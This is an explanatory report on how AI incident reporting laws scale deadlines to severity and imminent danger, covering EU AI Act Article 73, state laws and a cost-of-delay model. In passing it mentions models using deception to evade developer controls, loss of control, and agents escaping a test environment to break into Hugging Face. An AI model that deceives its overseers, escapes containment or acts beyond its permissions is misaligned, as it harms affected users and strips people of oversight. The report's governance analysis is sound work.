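# Scaling AI Incident Reporting Deadlines to Severity and Imminent Danger

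## What a tiered reporting deadline consists of

Incident reporting laws require a company or institution to tell a public authority when something it makes or runs has caused serious harm. Many of these laws set several deadlines, with less time to report when the harm is more serious or people are still in danger. Hospitals in California, for example, have five days to report an adverse event such as surgery on the wrong body part. They have only 24 hours if the event is an ongoing and urgent threat to patients, staff or visitors, under a state statute that Counsel Stack reproduces. Lawmakers have since applied this design to artificial intelligence. The European Union's AI Act allows two, ten or fifteen days, depending on what happened. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws with a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

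A tier is a class of incidents that share one reporting deadline. Some reporting duties have no tiers. For example, public companies in the United States have four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident once they determine that it is material to investors, as Merken and Scarcella explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026). The deadline is the same regardless of the incident's severity.

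### The six parts

Any tiered deadline has a reportable event, a reporter, a recipient, a trigger, a set of tiers with their criteria, and a default deadline.

The reportable event works as a gate. In the EU AI Act it is the "serious incident": an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to death, serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The three American states use a narrower event, the "critical safety incident", which has four kinds. As the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines them, they are:

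- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its output), or their alteration or theft, with death or bodily injury as the result;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning roughly a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
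- a model's use of deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception kind of incident can occur before any harm has. The tiers apply only to incidents that meet the definition, so an incident outside it has no deadline, however urgent it is.

The reporter is whoever must file the report, and the recipient is the authority that gets it. The recipient can change with the tier. In California, an ordinary report goes to the Office of Emergency Services, while a 24-hour disclosure goes to a police force, a public safety agency or another authority suited to the incident. A reporting deadline also needs a recipient that has already been appointed. In the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, several EU member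 states had still not appointed the national authorities that will supervise certain AI systems.

The trigger is the event or state of knowledge that starts the clock. If a model contributes to a death on 1 June and its developer learns of this on 20 June, a 15-day deadline counted from the incident expires on 16 June, four days before the developer learns of the death. A deadline counted from discovery expires on 5 July. Summaries can easily miss this difference. A California State Assembly committee analysis described the state's bill as requiring reports within 15 days of the incident, but the enacted text, also published by Counsel Stack, counts from the developer's discovery of it. The EU AI Act counts from the moment the company "becomes aware". In New York, under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422*, the clock can start as soon as the developer learns enough to reasonably believe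 that an incident has occurred, which will often be some time before it is certain. Illinois has the same test.

Each tier pairs a criterion with a deadline. The criterion may be the kind of harm, its scale, or whether the danger is continuing. A reportable incident that meets no shorter tier's criterion falls under the default deadline, which is the longest in each law. The default is 15 days in the AI Act and in California, and 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

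These periods are outer limits, at least in the EU. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, a company must report immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and in any event within the 15 days. A company that establishes the link on day three and files on day fourteen is therefore late. Short periods are workable because a company may usually file an incomplete initial report and complete or amend it later.

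### Severity and imminence

The severity of an incident and the imminence of further harm can each shorten the reporting deadline. Severity is how grave and widespread the harm has been so far. Imminence is how soon, and how probably, further harm will follow if nobody acts. In ordinary use, a "serious" incident can mean either, so the three invented cases below show how they can differ.

Suppose a city uses an AI system to rank emergency calls. The system ranks a heart attack below a noise complaint, the ambulance arrives forty minutes late, and the caller dies. The dispatchers switch the system off that evening, and no other city uses it, so imminence is close to nil even though severity is high. Investigators will want the report, and other cities considering a similar system may want it too, but nobody's life depends on whether it arrives on day one or day nine.

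An engineer at a heating company finds on a Thursday that the AI controller in several thousand gas boilers will fail to shut off the gas when the clocks change on Sunday. Nobody has been harmed, so the severity is zero, but the danger is imminent, and a report that arrives ten days later would be too late to serve as a warning.

An AI controller in office lifts has been closing the doors on people and has seriously injured two passengers since Monday. Lifts in a dozen other buildings run the same software and are still in use. The harm so far is less serious than a death, but the lifts could injure someone else this afternoon.

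A regulator who sorts by severity will put the dispatch death first and the lifts second, and will leave out the boilers. One who sorts by imminence will attend to the boilers and the lifts immediately and the dispatch death later. Both orders are reasonable, because regulators need to learn what went wrong and also to prevent harm where they still can.

The AI Act sets deadlines mostly by severity. If all three systems counted as high-risk under the Act, the deadline would be ten days for the dispatch death and fifteen for the lift injuries, even though only the lifts are still hurting people. The lift company must report immediately once it has linked the injuries to its software, which reduces this mismatch but doesn't remove it. The boilers would have no deadline until somebody was hurt, unless the fault also counted as a "widespread infringement", which includes breaches of EU law that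 are only likely to harm people's collective interests across several member states.

The American state laws use severity mainly to decide whether an incident must be reported, since three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. Imminence alone then decides whether the deadline is 24 hours or the default. Suppose the lifts ran on one of the very large models that these laws cover, and the injuries came from a loss of control over it. The developer would have to disclose the incident within 24 hours because the other lifts are still running. A comparable death from a system that is already off would get the default deadline. The boilers would again fall outside the law because they involve no injury and no deception by a model, which is odd for a rule about imminent danger.

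If the engineers repair the controllers by Saturday, the boiler case is a "near miss" under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), an EU code for developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. The code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have materialised but did not. Data on near misses belongs in a report about a serious incident, but a near miss does not trigger a reporting deadline by itself.

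### When an incident fits two tiers

When an incident falls under more than one deadline, the shorter one usually applies. Suppose an AI system in a regional electricity grid fails and irreversibly damages the transformers that supply a town, and a man dies when his ventilator loses power. The company that built the system learns of both on 3 March. The AI Act's ten-day limit for reporting a death would give it until 13 March, but the limit for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure is two days, so the company has to report by 5 March.

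This rule follows from how the deadlines in Article 73 of the Act fit together, though the article doesn't state it. The paragraphs on infrastructure and on deaths each override the fifteen-day default, but neither overrides the other, so both apply. A company that files on 12 March meets the deadline for deaths but misses the one for infrastructure, and it has to file by 5 March to meet both. By the same logic, if the company had first known only of the death and later learned what had happened to the transformers, the incident would move to the shorter tier, which is called an upgrade.

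On the natural reading of the American state laws, the short deadline adds a duty and does not replace the long one, because the two reports go to different recipients. A Californian developer that warns the police within 24 hours would still owe the Office of Emergency Services a report by day fifteen. The California and New York texts make the longer duty "subject to" the shorter, which leaves a little room to argue otherwise; the Illinois text has no such words. Press accounts tend to miss this distinction. CalMatters (2025), a Californian news outlet, described California's law as requiring reports to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, which implies a single report with a shorter deadline in urgent cases.

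### Who has to report

The EU AI Act places separate reporting duties on two groups of providers, and draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) distinguishes between them. Article 73 covers providers of high-risk AI systems, which include those used in hiring, education, law enforcement, migration and access to essential services, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. A provider is a company or public body that develops a system, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A deployer, meaning an organisation that uses such a system in its work, is not the main reporter, but the deadline can run from when it learns of an incident. Article 55 covers providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", in effect the most capable ones. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under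 the EU AI Act* quotes the requirement that they report "without undue delay". The article sets no deadline in days, but the code of practice does for the companies that sign it.

The state laws cover frontier developers, companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists xAI and OpenAI as the only publicly known frontier developers on 26 January 2026, a count that is now almost a year old. OpenAI was the only known "large" frontier developer, a class that in Illinois begins at $500 million in annual revenue. Frontier developers of every size must report incidents, but in Illinois only large ones face a civil penalty for failing to do so. No federal law fills the gaps in these state laws. Merken and Scarcella found no system that generally requires AI companies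 to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models when they discover it.

### The deadlines side by side

The EU's reporting duty, Article 73, has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. A week earlier, the EU published the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that postponed the rules on high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The regulation postponed the provisions that determine which systems are high-risk, but not Article 73 itself. The reporting duty therefore formally applies, but the classification it depends on does not yet, so it is hard to see which company could owe a report under it before December 2027.

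The duty on general-purpose models has no such gap and has applied since August 2025. Among the states, only California's law is in effect, and it has the longest default deadline. Illinois allows 72 hours, as New York does. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois deadline is considerably shorter than California's 15 days.

| Law | Tiers and deadlines | Recipient | Applies from |
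|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Widespread infringement or critical infrastructure: 2 days<br>Death: 10 days<br>Default: 15 days | National market surveillance authority; AI Office in some cases | 2 August 2026 (high-risk rules: 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028) |
| EU code of practice | Critical infrastructure: 2 days<br>Serious cybersecurity breach: 5 days<br>Death: 10 days<br>Default: 15 days | AI Office; national authorities as applicable | 2 August 2025 |
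| California | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury: 24 hours<br>Default: 15 days | 24 hours: appropriate authority, such as police<br>Default: Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2026 |
| New York | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury: 24 hours<br>Default: 72 hours | 24 hours: appropriate authority, such as police<br>Default: state office that administers the law | 1 January 2027 |
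| Illinois | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury: 24 hours<br>Default: 72 hours | 24 hours: appropriate authority, such as police<br>Default: state emergency management agency and Attorney General | 1 January 2027 |

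## Why the law sets different deadlines for different incidents

An authority that learns of an incident on day two can prevent more harm than one that learns of it on day fifteen. But a company that has investigated for two weeks can usually tell whether its system was the cause, so its report is less likely to lead officials to investigate a fault that doesn't exist. A reporting deadline is a compromise between early warning and accuracy. If the right balance differs between incidents, a single deadline will be too late for some and too early for others.

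### A simple model of delay

The trade-off is easier to see with numbers. The model below is an illustration, not a reconstruction of how lawmakers reasoned. Let t be the number of days between discovering an incident and reporting it:

cost(t) = h·p·t + C·q·e^(−kt)

The first term is the price of waiting: h is the harm that continues each day, and p is the share of it that an alerted authority could prevent. The second term is the price of reporting too soon. C is the cost of a false or useless report, q is the probability on the first day that the report would be one, and k is the speed at which investigation resolves the doubt. The total is lowest at

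t* = (1/k)·ln(C·q·k / (h·p))

or at zero when this is negative, which means that the company should report at once.

If k is 0.2, the doubt halves about every three and a half days. If C·q is also 100 units of harm, the best time to report is after about 15 days when the preventable harm is 1 unit a day, 9.5 days when it is 3 units, and about 2 days when it is 13. At 20 units or more a day, the company should report immediately. These values were chosen to produce times close to the AI Act's deadlines of fifteen, ten and two days, so the match is not evidence that the Act's deadlines are right. Each doubling of the daily preventable harm shortens the best time by only three and a half days, so an incident has to be about thirteen times as dangerous per day to justify a deadline of two days instead of fifteen.

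If a legislature had to set one deadline for all three incidents, the best choice would be 6.3 days. The table compares that with a separate deadline for each.

| Preventable harm per day (h·p) | Best reporting time | Cost at that time | Cost at 6.3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 days | 20 | 35 |
| 3 | 9.5 days | 43 | 47 |
| 13 | 2.2 days | 93 | 110 |
| All three | | 156 | 192 |

Tiered deadlines reduce the total by a little under a fifth here. They reduce it much more when compared with a badly chosen single deadline, such as fifteen days for every incident, which would bring the total to 270.

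The formula does not include the number of people an incident has already hurt. Past severity matters only as evidence about h, since a system that has killed someone and is still running is more likely to kill again than one that has never hurt anybody. Once the operators have switched the system off, that evidence is misleading. In the invented emergency-call case, h falls to zero on the first evening, and the formula then puts no limit on waiting. A default deadline for incidents that are over therefore needs some other justification. One reason is that logs get overwritten and engineers forget what they did. Another is that other users of similar systems may want to learn from the incident. The European Commission also lists accountability and public trust among the aims of Article 73, along with detecting risks early and acting quickly.

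The loss from a mistaken report depends partly on the law. If the authority accepts a three-line notice marked as unconfirmed, C·q might fall from 100 to 10. The best reporting time then drops from 15 days to 3.5 for the mildest of the three incidents, and to zero for the other two. Separate deadlines would reduce the total loss by only 5%, from 30 under a uniform rule of immediate reporting to 28.5, which removes most of the reason for having them.

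Lowering k, the speed of the investigation, can either delay the best time to report or bring it to zero. With a preventable harm of 1 a day, cutting the speed to a quarter (k = 0.05) raises the best time from 15 days to 32, because the doubt takes longer to clear. At k = 0.01, the best time is zero, because the company learns too little from waiting to justify a day of harm. So when nobody can yet explain an AI model's failure, the company has reason to wait only if it expects to understand the failure soon.

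Finally, p depends on the authority. If nobody there reads reports at the weekend, or nobody has the power to act on them, a 24-hour deadline prevents nothing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* distinguishes having a mechanism to receive reports from having the capacity to act on them. The Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, recommends that institutions build response capacity in parallel with reporting duties.

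### The reasons regulators give

The AI Act barely explains why its deadlines differ. The text reproduced in Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* states that the reporting period "shall take account of the severity" of the incident, without giving a reason.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gave a much fuller explanation when it revised its own deadlines in *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000). It had proposed deadlines of one hour, eight hours and sixty days. Most commenters, nearly all of them power companies, liked this simplicity and saw no need for more levels. North Carolina, whose radiation officials advise the state's decision-makers in an emergency, disagreed because it feared that later reports would delay decisions on public health. The NRC decided to keep a four-hour deadline as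 well, reasoning that four levels would let it match each deadline more closely to how soon it might have to act.

Each tier in the final rule matches an action the agency might have to take. Companies that declare an emergency must report it within one hour. They have four hours to report events that may cause public concern or require a reasonably prompt response, such as partly activating the agency's response plan. They have eight hours for events that may call for action within about a day, such as a special inspection. Written reports, which are used for longer-term analysis, are due within sixty days. The one-, four- and eight-hour tiers are still in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

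In the terms of the model, the NRC sorted events by how much an early report would let it do, which produces a different order from a ranking by harm. A company has eight hours to report taking a radioactively contaminated person to an outside hospital. It has only four to report an event related to health and safety for which it plans a press release, because the NRC may have to answer questions about it that afternoon. Power companies argued for more time on written reports, saying that sixty days instead of thirty would let engineers finish their evaluations and make the reports more accurate, with fewer revisions.

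American cybersecurity officials proposed a similar design in 2023, in a federal report that tried to reconcile dozens of overlapping rules. Skadden's *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes* (2023) describes a standard period of 72 hours for most incidents, and possibly a shorter one for breaches that affect national security or public health. *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting* includes disruptions to national critical functions among the incidents that may need an earlier report. The same recommendation calls for timelines that let companies determine the full impact of an incident, which 72 hours will often not allow.

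### Severity as a stand-in for danger

The AI Act sets deadlines mostly by severity, which seems odd if continuing danger is what should shorten them. The usual defence is that severity is easier to observe. A company and a regulator can both check whether someone has died, but to judge whether harm is imminent they have to predict what will happen, and people predict badly under pressure.

The defence works for deaths but less well for most other harm. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared reporting frameworks in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* and noted that, at the time of the report, a reporter may struggle to assess how many users were harmed or whether the harm can be remedied. For critical infrastructure, the AI Act's two-day deadline applies only to disruptions that are both serious and irreversible, so a reporter has to predict, for example, whether a damaged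 substation will return to service. If the answer is still unclear within the two days, the Commission's draft guidance asks for an initial report, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) explains.

Much of the harm from AI incidents also happens where developers can't see it. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) developed eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response and applied them to ten incidents. They found a class of cases in which the developer sees the dangerous event but not its result. A developer may know that its model helped somebody with a biological weapon, or that a thief has copied its weights, and never learn whether anyone was hurt. Such a developer may find imminence easier to judge than severity, because it can at least check whether the model is still running and whether the thief still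 has access.

Gomez and colleagues argue that escalating before any harm has occurred is justified when the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single actor can see both the path to the harm and the harm itself. They cite as precedent the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report even a single case of smallpox. The country doesn't have to measure or forecast harm, because smallpox is easy enough to confirm and experts have already settled how dangerous an unreported case would be. An AI law could similarly require reports of any event on a short list. Gomez and colleagues propose listing assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and loss of developer control. The drawback is that such a list will miss dangers nobody thought to include.

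Some continuing harm does not fit a deadline of any length. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If that counts as continuing danger, every day would be an emergency and the company would have to report indefinitely. They suggest reporting abnormal changes in the rate of harm instead, as banks do with fraud losses. This would give the deadline a starting point, but the agreed categories and baselines it requires do not exist yet.

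### Limited attention

A second argument for tiers is that officials can't look at everything at once. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed incident reporting in nine American safety-critical industries and warned against thresholds so low that reports of doubtful use flood the system. Sidhu and colleagues add that a wider duty to report burdens the authority as well as the company, particularly if officials have to review each report by hand. According to Freshfields, EU authorities must also take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report.

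Most of this is relevant to which incidents must be reported, and much less to when. An authority that receives a thousand reports a year will still receive nearly a thousand if the deadlines are later. When the NRC said that its revised rules would help it focus on the most significant issues, it was describing the effect of two changes, because the rules changed the deadlines and also no longer required reports of many minor events.

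Tiers do help in two smaller ways. A longer default deadline gives companies time to rule out some suspected incidents, which reduces the number of useless reports. A 24-hour rule also marks the reports filed under it as urgent, so a duty officer knows to open them first. A checkbox on the form could do that too, but companies might tick it too freely, while a short deadline discourages them from claiming urgency without cause.

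### Time to contain the incident

The opposing argument, based on containment, is that the most urgent incidents deserve the longest deadlines. While an incident is still going on, the engineers who understand it are busy stopping it, and they would also have to explain it to the authority. A demanding report due within 24 hours takes them away from stopping the incident just when h is highest.

That objection would be right if the law required a full account on the first day, but it is much weaker if a phone call is enough. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a line that officials answer around the clock, or a form with space for a brief narrative, the effects so far and the steps taken. A company's lawyer could complete the form with little of an engineer's time. Under the AI Act, a provider must inform the authorities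 before it carries out an investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. A company that needs to reconfigure a system to find the fault therefore has its own reason to call early.

### One deadline for every incident

Ortega's proposal is also the best case for a single short deadline. It would require AI companies to report any incident within 24 hours of discovering it. This period is a compromise between companies' need for time to consult experts and decide whether an event is reportable, and the government's possible need to start containing it quickly. With a single deadline, companies also wouldn't spend the first day arguing about which tier an incident belongs in, and they would have no tier with a longer deadline to favor.

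The proposal can use a single 24-hour deadline because it covers few events. Before releasing a frontier system, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable risk to national security. It would then report only events that weaken a claim in that document. If nearly every reportable event might be the start of something very grave, there is less need to sort events by severity. Even so, Ortega accepts that many of these incidents will need no immediate containment, for example because they are near misses. For those, the 24-hour limit makes the report worse without preventing any harm. Nuclear power, one of the existing systems that the proposal takes as models, has several deadlines, ranging from one hour to 24 hours.

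European data protection law offers the best case for a longer uniform deadline. Companies currently have 72 hours to notify the authority of a personal data breach. A Commission proposal would extend this to 96 hours and require notice only of breaches likely to create a high risk for individuals (Clifford Chance, 2026). The extra day would let companies gather information, assess the breach and work out whether they have to report it, according to Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB and EDPS Back Digital Omnibus Simplification*. The EU's data protection bodies support both changes, concluding in the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* that these would cut the administrative burden significantly without affecting the protection of personal data.

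The combination makes sense if p is small, even though the breaches that remain reportable would be the more dangerous ones and would have a longer deadline. A data protection authority can seldom retrieve stolen data, so telling it a day later does little harm. A separate duty covers warnings to the people affected, who can change their passwords. A day's delay can do more harm when the authority has the power to order a company to withdraw a dangerous AI system.

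The third alternative is to require a brief notice immediately and fuller reports later. The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive works this way. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72. ILR, Luxembourg's regulator, adds a final report after a month, and accepts the early warning even when the company cannot yet define the impact and the incident may turn out not to be significant. Every incident goes through the same stages, so nobody has to predict on the first day how bad it will be. Wei and Heim think phased reporting may also suit high-severity AI incidents, because the first report lets the government decide whether to respond while the company keeps investigating.

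Requiring a bare notice at once is the most serious rival to tiers, because it undermines the reason for having them. When C is close to zero, the model implies immediate notice of nearly everything. But C is never quite zero, because somebody has to read each notice and decide whether to act. If a law covers minor incidents as well as grave ones, urgent notices may wait behind the rest. A bare notice at once works best where the reportable class is small or the authority is well staffed, and neither condition will hold for every AI law.

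### What LawAI and the Frontier Model Forum propose

Two recent contributions apply these arguments to AI developers. The Frontier Model Forum warns against deadlines that implicitly assume a company has already finished its root-cause analysis or measured the full impact. It says such deadlines lead to premature and unreliable reports or place unrealistic burdens on those who file them. The Forum's members would have to file these reports, so they have an interest in longer deadlines, but the point is sound. However, it is only a reason to limit what the first report must contain, and that report can still be due early. A law that accepts an incomplete initial report largely meets the objection. The objection still applies if finished analysis is needed to decide whether an incident is reportable or which tier it belongs to, as may be the case with the term "irreversible" in the AI Act.

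In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) would reserve rapid reporting for a small subset of the most severe incidents, those that need a quick response from the police or others. They say many other events could have longer deadlines, which would let companies concentrate on mitigation and still provide the important information later. Where even a rapid report would interfere with mitigation, they suggest a simple notice first and a thorough report once the event is over or officials ask for it. They wrote for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

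In exchange for the relaxed timelines, Arnold and Llerena want the reporting duty to cover far more, including model theft and loss of control that have not yet harmed anyone. They think a basic report takes little effort and that governments learn too little from a law that requires reports only after mass harm. The Forum would leave near misses and other early warning signs to voluntary sharing, because it expects a broad duty to produce so many reports that the useful ones are missed. Both sides could accept fast notice of the gravest incidents. They disagree mainly about C, the burden of a report that turns out not to matter. A longer deadline for lesser incidents is one way to limit that burden as the duty widens.

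Arnold and Llerena put the Hugging Face breach among the events that may allow a relaxed timeline. That is questionable, because they also list whether any of the harm was ongoing among the things the public still did not know. Under the delay model, whether harm is ongoing matters most to the choice of deadline, so a law based on their proposal would have to require that information on the first day, even if everything else could wait.

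## The EU AI Act: two, ten and fifteen days

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, set a single deadline of fifteen days for every serious incident. The European Parliament and the member states later negotiated shorter limits for deaths, damage to critical infrastructure and "widespread infringements". The deadlines and much of the wording match an older EU law on medical devices. But the shortest deadline in the device law is for urgent threats to health, and the AI Act has no equivalent tier.

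### The wording of Article 73

In the default tier, under Article 73(2), a company must report immediately once it has established a causal link "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and within fifteen days at most. In the text on the European Commission's website, the instruction to take account of an incident's severity refers only to the fifteen-day period, so it must do more than introduce the shorter tiers. Presumably a company whose system has put thirty people in hospital should use less of the fifteen days than one whose system has ruined a warehouse. But the Act doesn't specify how many days less, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) omits the instruction, so an authority would struggle to fine a company for failing to follow it.

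Article 73(3) shortens the deadline for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must report "immediately", and no later than two days after it "becomes aware of that incident". The provision contains no test of causation.

Article 73(4) allows up to ten days to report a death, but the provider must report "as soon as it suspects" a causal relationship between its system and the incident. This is the lowest of the reporting thresholds, since suspicion requires less evidence than reasonable likelihood. A company that sees a one-in-ten chance that its software contributed to a death suspects a link, even though it could hardly call one likely. In most cases, the report will therefore be due as soon as the provider suspects a link. The ten-day limit will matter mainly to a company that knows of a death but has no reason yet to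 connect it with its own system.

The limits make more sense if they run from when a company learns of the harm, which gives it ten or fifteen days at most to find out whether its system was involved. A serious incident is by definition one that an AI system has led to, so on a strict reading a company can't be aware of one without at least suspecting an AI system, and the ten-day limit would hardly ever matter. A provider that needs more time can file an initial report under Article 73(5), and the Act sets no date for the complete one.

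| Incident | When the provider must report immediately | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread infringement or infrastructure disruption | On becoming aware of it | 2 days after awareness |
| Death | On establishing or suspecting a causal link | 10 days after awareness |
| Any other serious incident | On establishing a causal link or its reasonable likelihood | 15 days after awareness |

The Act is also unclear about whose awareness starts the deadline. It counts from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. If the two days start when a hospital learns of an incident, the company that made its software could have only one day left to report, because the European Commission's draft gives deployers up to 24 hours to inform the provider. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, calls that 24-hour period pragmatic. The draft is inconsistent, counting from the awareness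 of the "provider/deployer" in one paragraph and of the provider alone in another. On a narrower reading, a deployer's awareness matters only when the deployer has to file the report itself, which under the draft happens when the provider has not answered within 24 hours.

### What the device law has and the AI Act lacks

The two-, ten- and fifteen-day limits all appear in Article 87 of the EU's medical device law, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017). The article also requires the reporting period to take account of severity, and its ten-day tier includes the words "as soon as it suspects". *Vigilance compared to the MDD* traces the two shorter limits to earlier guidelines for device manufacturers, the European Commission's *MEDDEV 2 12-1 rev. 8 Vigilance*. Those guidelines set a default of thirty days, which the regulation cut to fifteen, according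 to Oriel STAT's *EU MDR IVDR Vigilance Reporting Requirements*.

The two laws differ most in the two-day tier. A device manufacturer must report a "serious public health threat" within two days. The regulation defines this as an event that could result in an imminent risk of death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or serious illness, and that may require prompt remedial action. The event must also be able to cause significant illness or death, or be unusual or unexpected for the place and time. The two days run from when the manufacturer "becomes aware of that threat", which can be before the device has hurt anyone.

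The AI Act has no equivalent. Its drafters needed terms that would also fit discrimination, environmental damage and blackouts, which may be why they did not keep a category limited to health. The new tier covers some of those harms, and the Commission's draft counts public health among the collective interests that a widespread infringement can damage. But an incident now falls in the two-day tier only if it involves a breach of law across several countries or permanent damage to infrastructure, so a system that is likely to kill someone tomorrow in one country does not qualify.

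Smaller changes in the wording also give AI companies more time. The device regulation's ten-day tier covers death and an "unanticipated serious deterioration in a person's state of health", while the AI Act's covers only death. A pacemaker manufacturer therefore has ten days to report a fault that leaves someone paralysed, while the provider of an AI-controlled lift has fifteen. In the default tier, a device manufacturer must report immediately once a causal link is reasonably possible, but an AI provider can wait until one is reasonably likely.

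The final Act also defines a serious incident more narrowly than the device regulation, which includes incidents that might have led, or might still lead, to serious harm. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act used the same wording, but under the final Act the system must have led to the harm. Article 73 therefore doesn't cover near misses, which a device manufacturer may have to report.

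### Widespread infringements

Article 3(61) of the Act defines a widespread infringement as an act or omission contrary to EU law "protecting the interest of individuals", with effects in several countries. The definition describes two patterns:

- **Cross-border:** the breach has harmed, or is likely to harm, the collective interests of people in at least two other member states. "Other" excludes the state where the breach took place, the provider's home state and, if a deployer committed the breach, the deployer's.
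- **Parallel:** the same operator commits breaches with common features in at least three member states at the same time, and these have harmed or are likely to harm people's collective interests.

The definition comes, with small changes, from the EU's 2017 regulation on cooperation between consumer protection authorities. There it describes traders who break consumer law in several countries, for example by selling the same misleading subscription across Europe, and it helps determine when national authorities coordinate enforcement. It does not measure urgency or oblige traders to report themselves. The AI Act also omits the "or" that the consumer regulation has between the two patterns, leaving only a semicolon and some doubt about whether an infringement has to fit both.

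The phrase "likely to harm" could have brought some dangers into the two-day tier before they hurt anyone, but the European Commission's draft excludes most of them by requiring a widespread infringement to be a serious incident as well. Article 73 gives this reading some support, because paragraph 3 shortens the deadline for "the report referred to in paragraph 1", and paragraph 1 covers only serious incidents. But paragraph 3 lists widespread infringements separately from the serious incidents it covers, and the draft's introduction says Article 73 applies to both. If the Commission's reading holds, the invented boilers whose AI controller is about to fail would probably have no reporting deadline, even if the fault broke EU law in ten countries, because it has not yet hurt anyone.

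Breaches of fundamental-rights duties are the main exception, since they can be serious incidents without any physical harm. Under the draft, they count only if they significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, such as when a recruitment system excludes candidates because of their ethnicity. The system's provider has fifteen days to report this if it happens in one country, but only two days if it happens in three.

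### Two days for discrimination, ten for a death

Article 73 therefore gives a provider two days to report a recruitment system that rejects candidates of one ethnicity in Spain, Italy and Austria, but ten days to report a system that has killed someone.

The best defence of allowing two days for a widespread infringement but ten for a death is that a death is often a single event that is over by the time anyone reports it, while a discriminatory system goes on rejecting people until somebody stops it. If the system screens 3,000 candidates a day and wrongly rejects 2% of them, reporting after ten days instead of two adds 480 victims. Each national authority may see only a handful of complaints, whereas the provider can see the whole pattern.

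That is a good argument for a short deadline wherever harm is broad and continuing, but Article 73 does not apply it consistently. If an AI system has killed one patient and is still running in forty hospitals, its provider has ten days to report the death if all forty are in France. Yet the two-day deadline for cross-border breaches covers a breach that "has harmed" people and has since stopped. The harm to a rejected candidate is also easier to remedy than a death, because the company can reconsider or compensate the candidate.

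The two-day limit is also hard to enforce. To know of a widespread infringement, a company has to conclude that its own conduct, or its customer's, broke EU law in several countries, and reporting it may look like an admission of guilt. Its lawyers could take weeks to agree on that, and until then the company can argue that it is not yet aware of an infringement. A company that suspects a link to a death cannot make that argument. Authorities may well learn of deaths sooner than discrimination, even though the limit for deaths is longer. If what matters is how widespread the harm is and whether it is continuing, it would be simpler to base the deadline on those criteria, for deaths as well as for discrimination.

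### A hospital triage system

An invented example shows how an incident can move between the tiers. A Belgian company sells software that ranks patients in emergency departments by urgency, a use the Act lists as high-risk. For now, we assume that the software is not a medical device, that the hospital and the company learn of each event on the same day, and that the events happen in 2028, when the rules for such systems apply.

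On Wednesday 1 March, a patient in Ghent loses a foot to sepsis after the software ranks her as non-urgent and she waits five hours. Permanent impairment is serious harm to health under the Commission's draft, so the default fifteen-day deadline applies and the company has until 16 March. If its engineers rerun her record on 3 March and find that the software misreads low blood pressure in people who take a common heart drug, a causal link becomes reasonably likely. The company must then report immediately, thirteen days before the deadline.

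Suppose instead that the engineers are still looking on Tuesday 7 March, when the patient dies. The incident moves to the ten-day tier, but the starting date is uncertain because Article 73(4) counts from awareness of "the serious incident". If that means the original incident, which the company has known about since 1 March, the deadline becomes 11 March. If the death is a new incident, the ten days end on 17 March, a day after the deadline for the injury.

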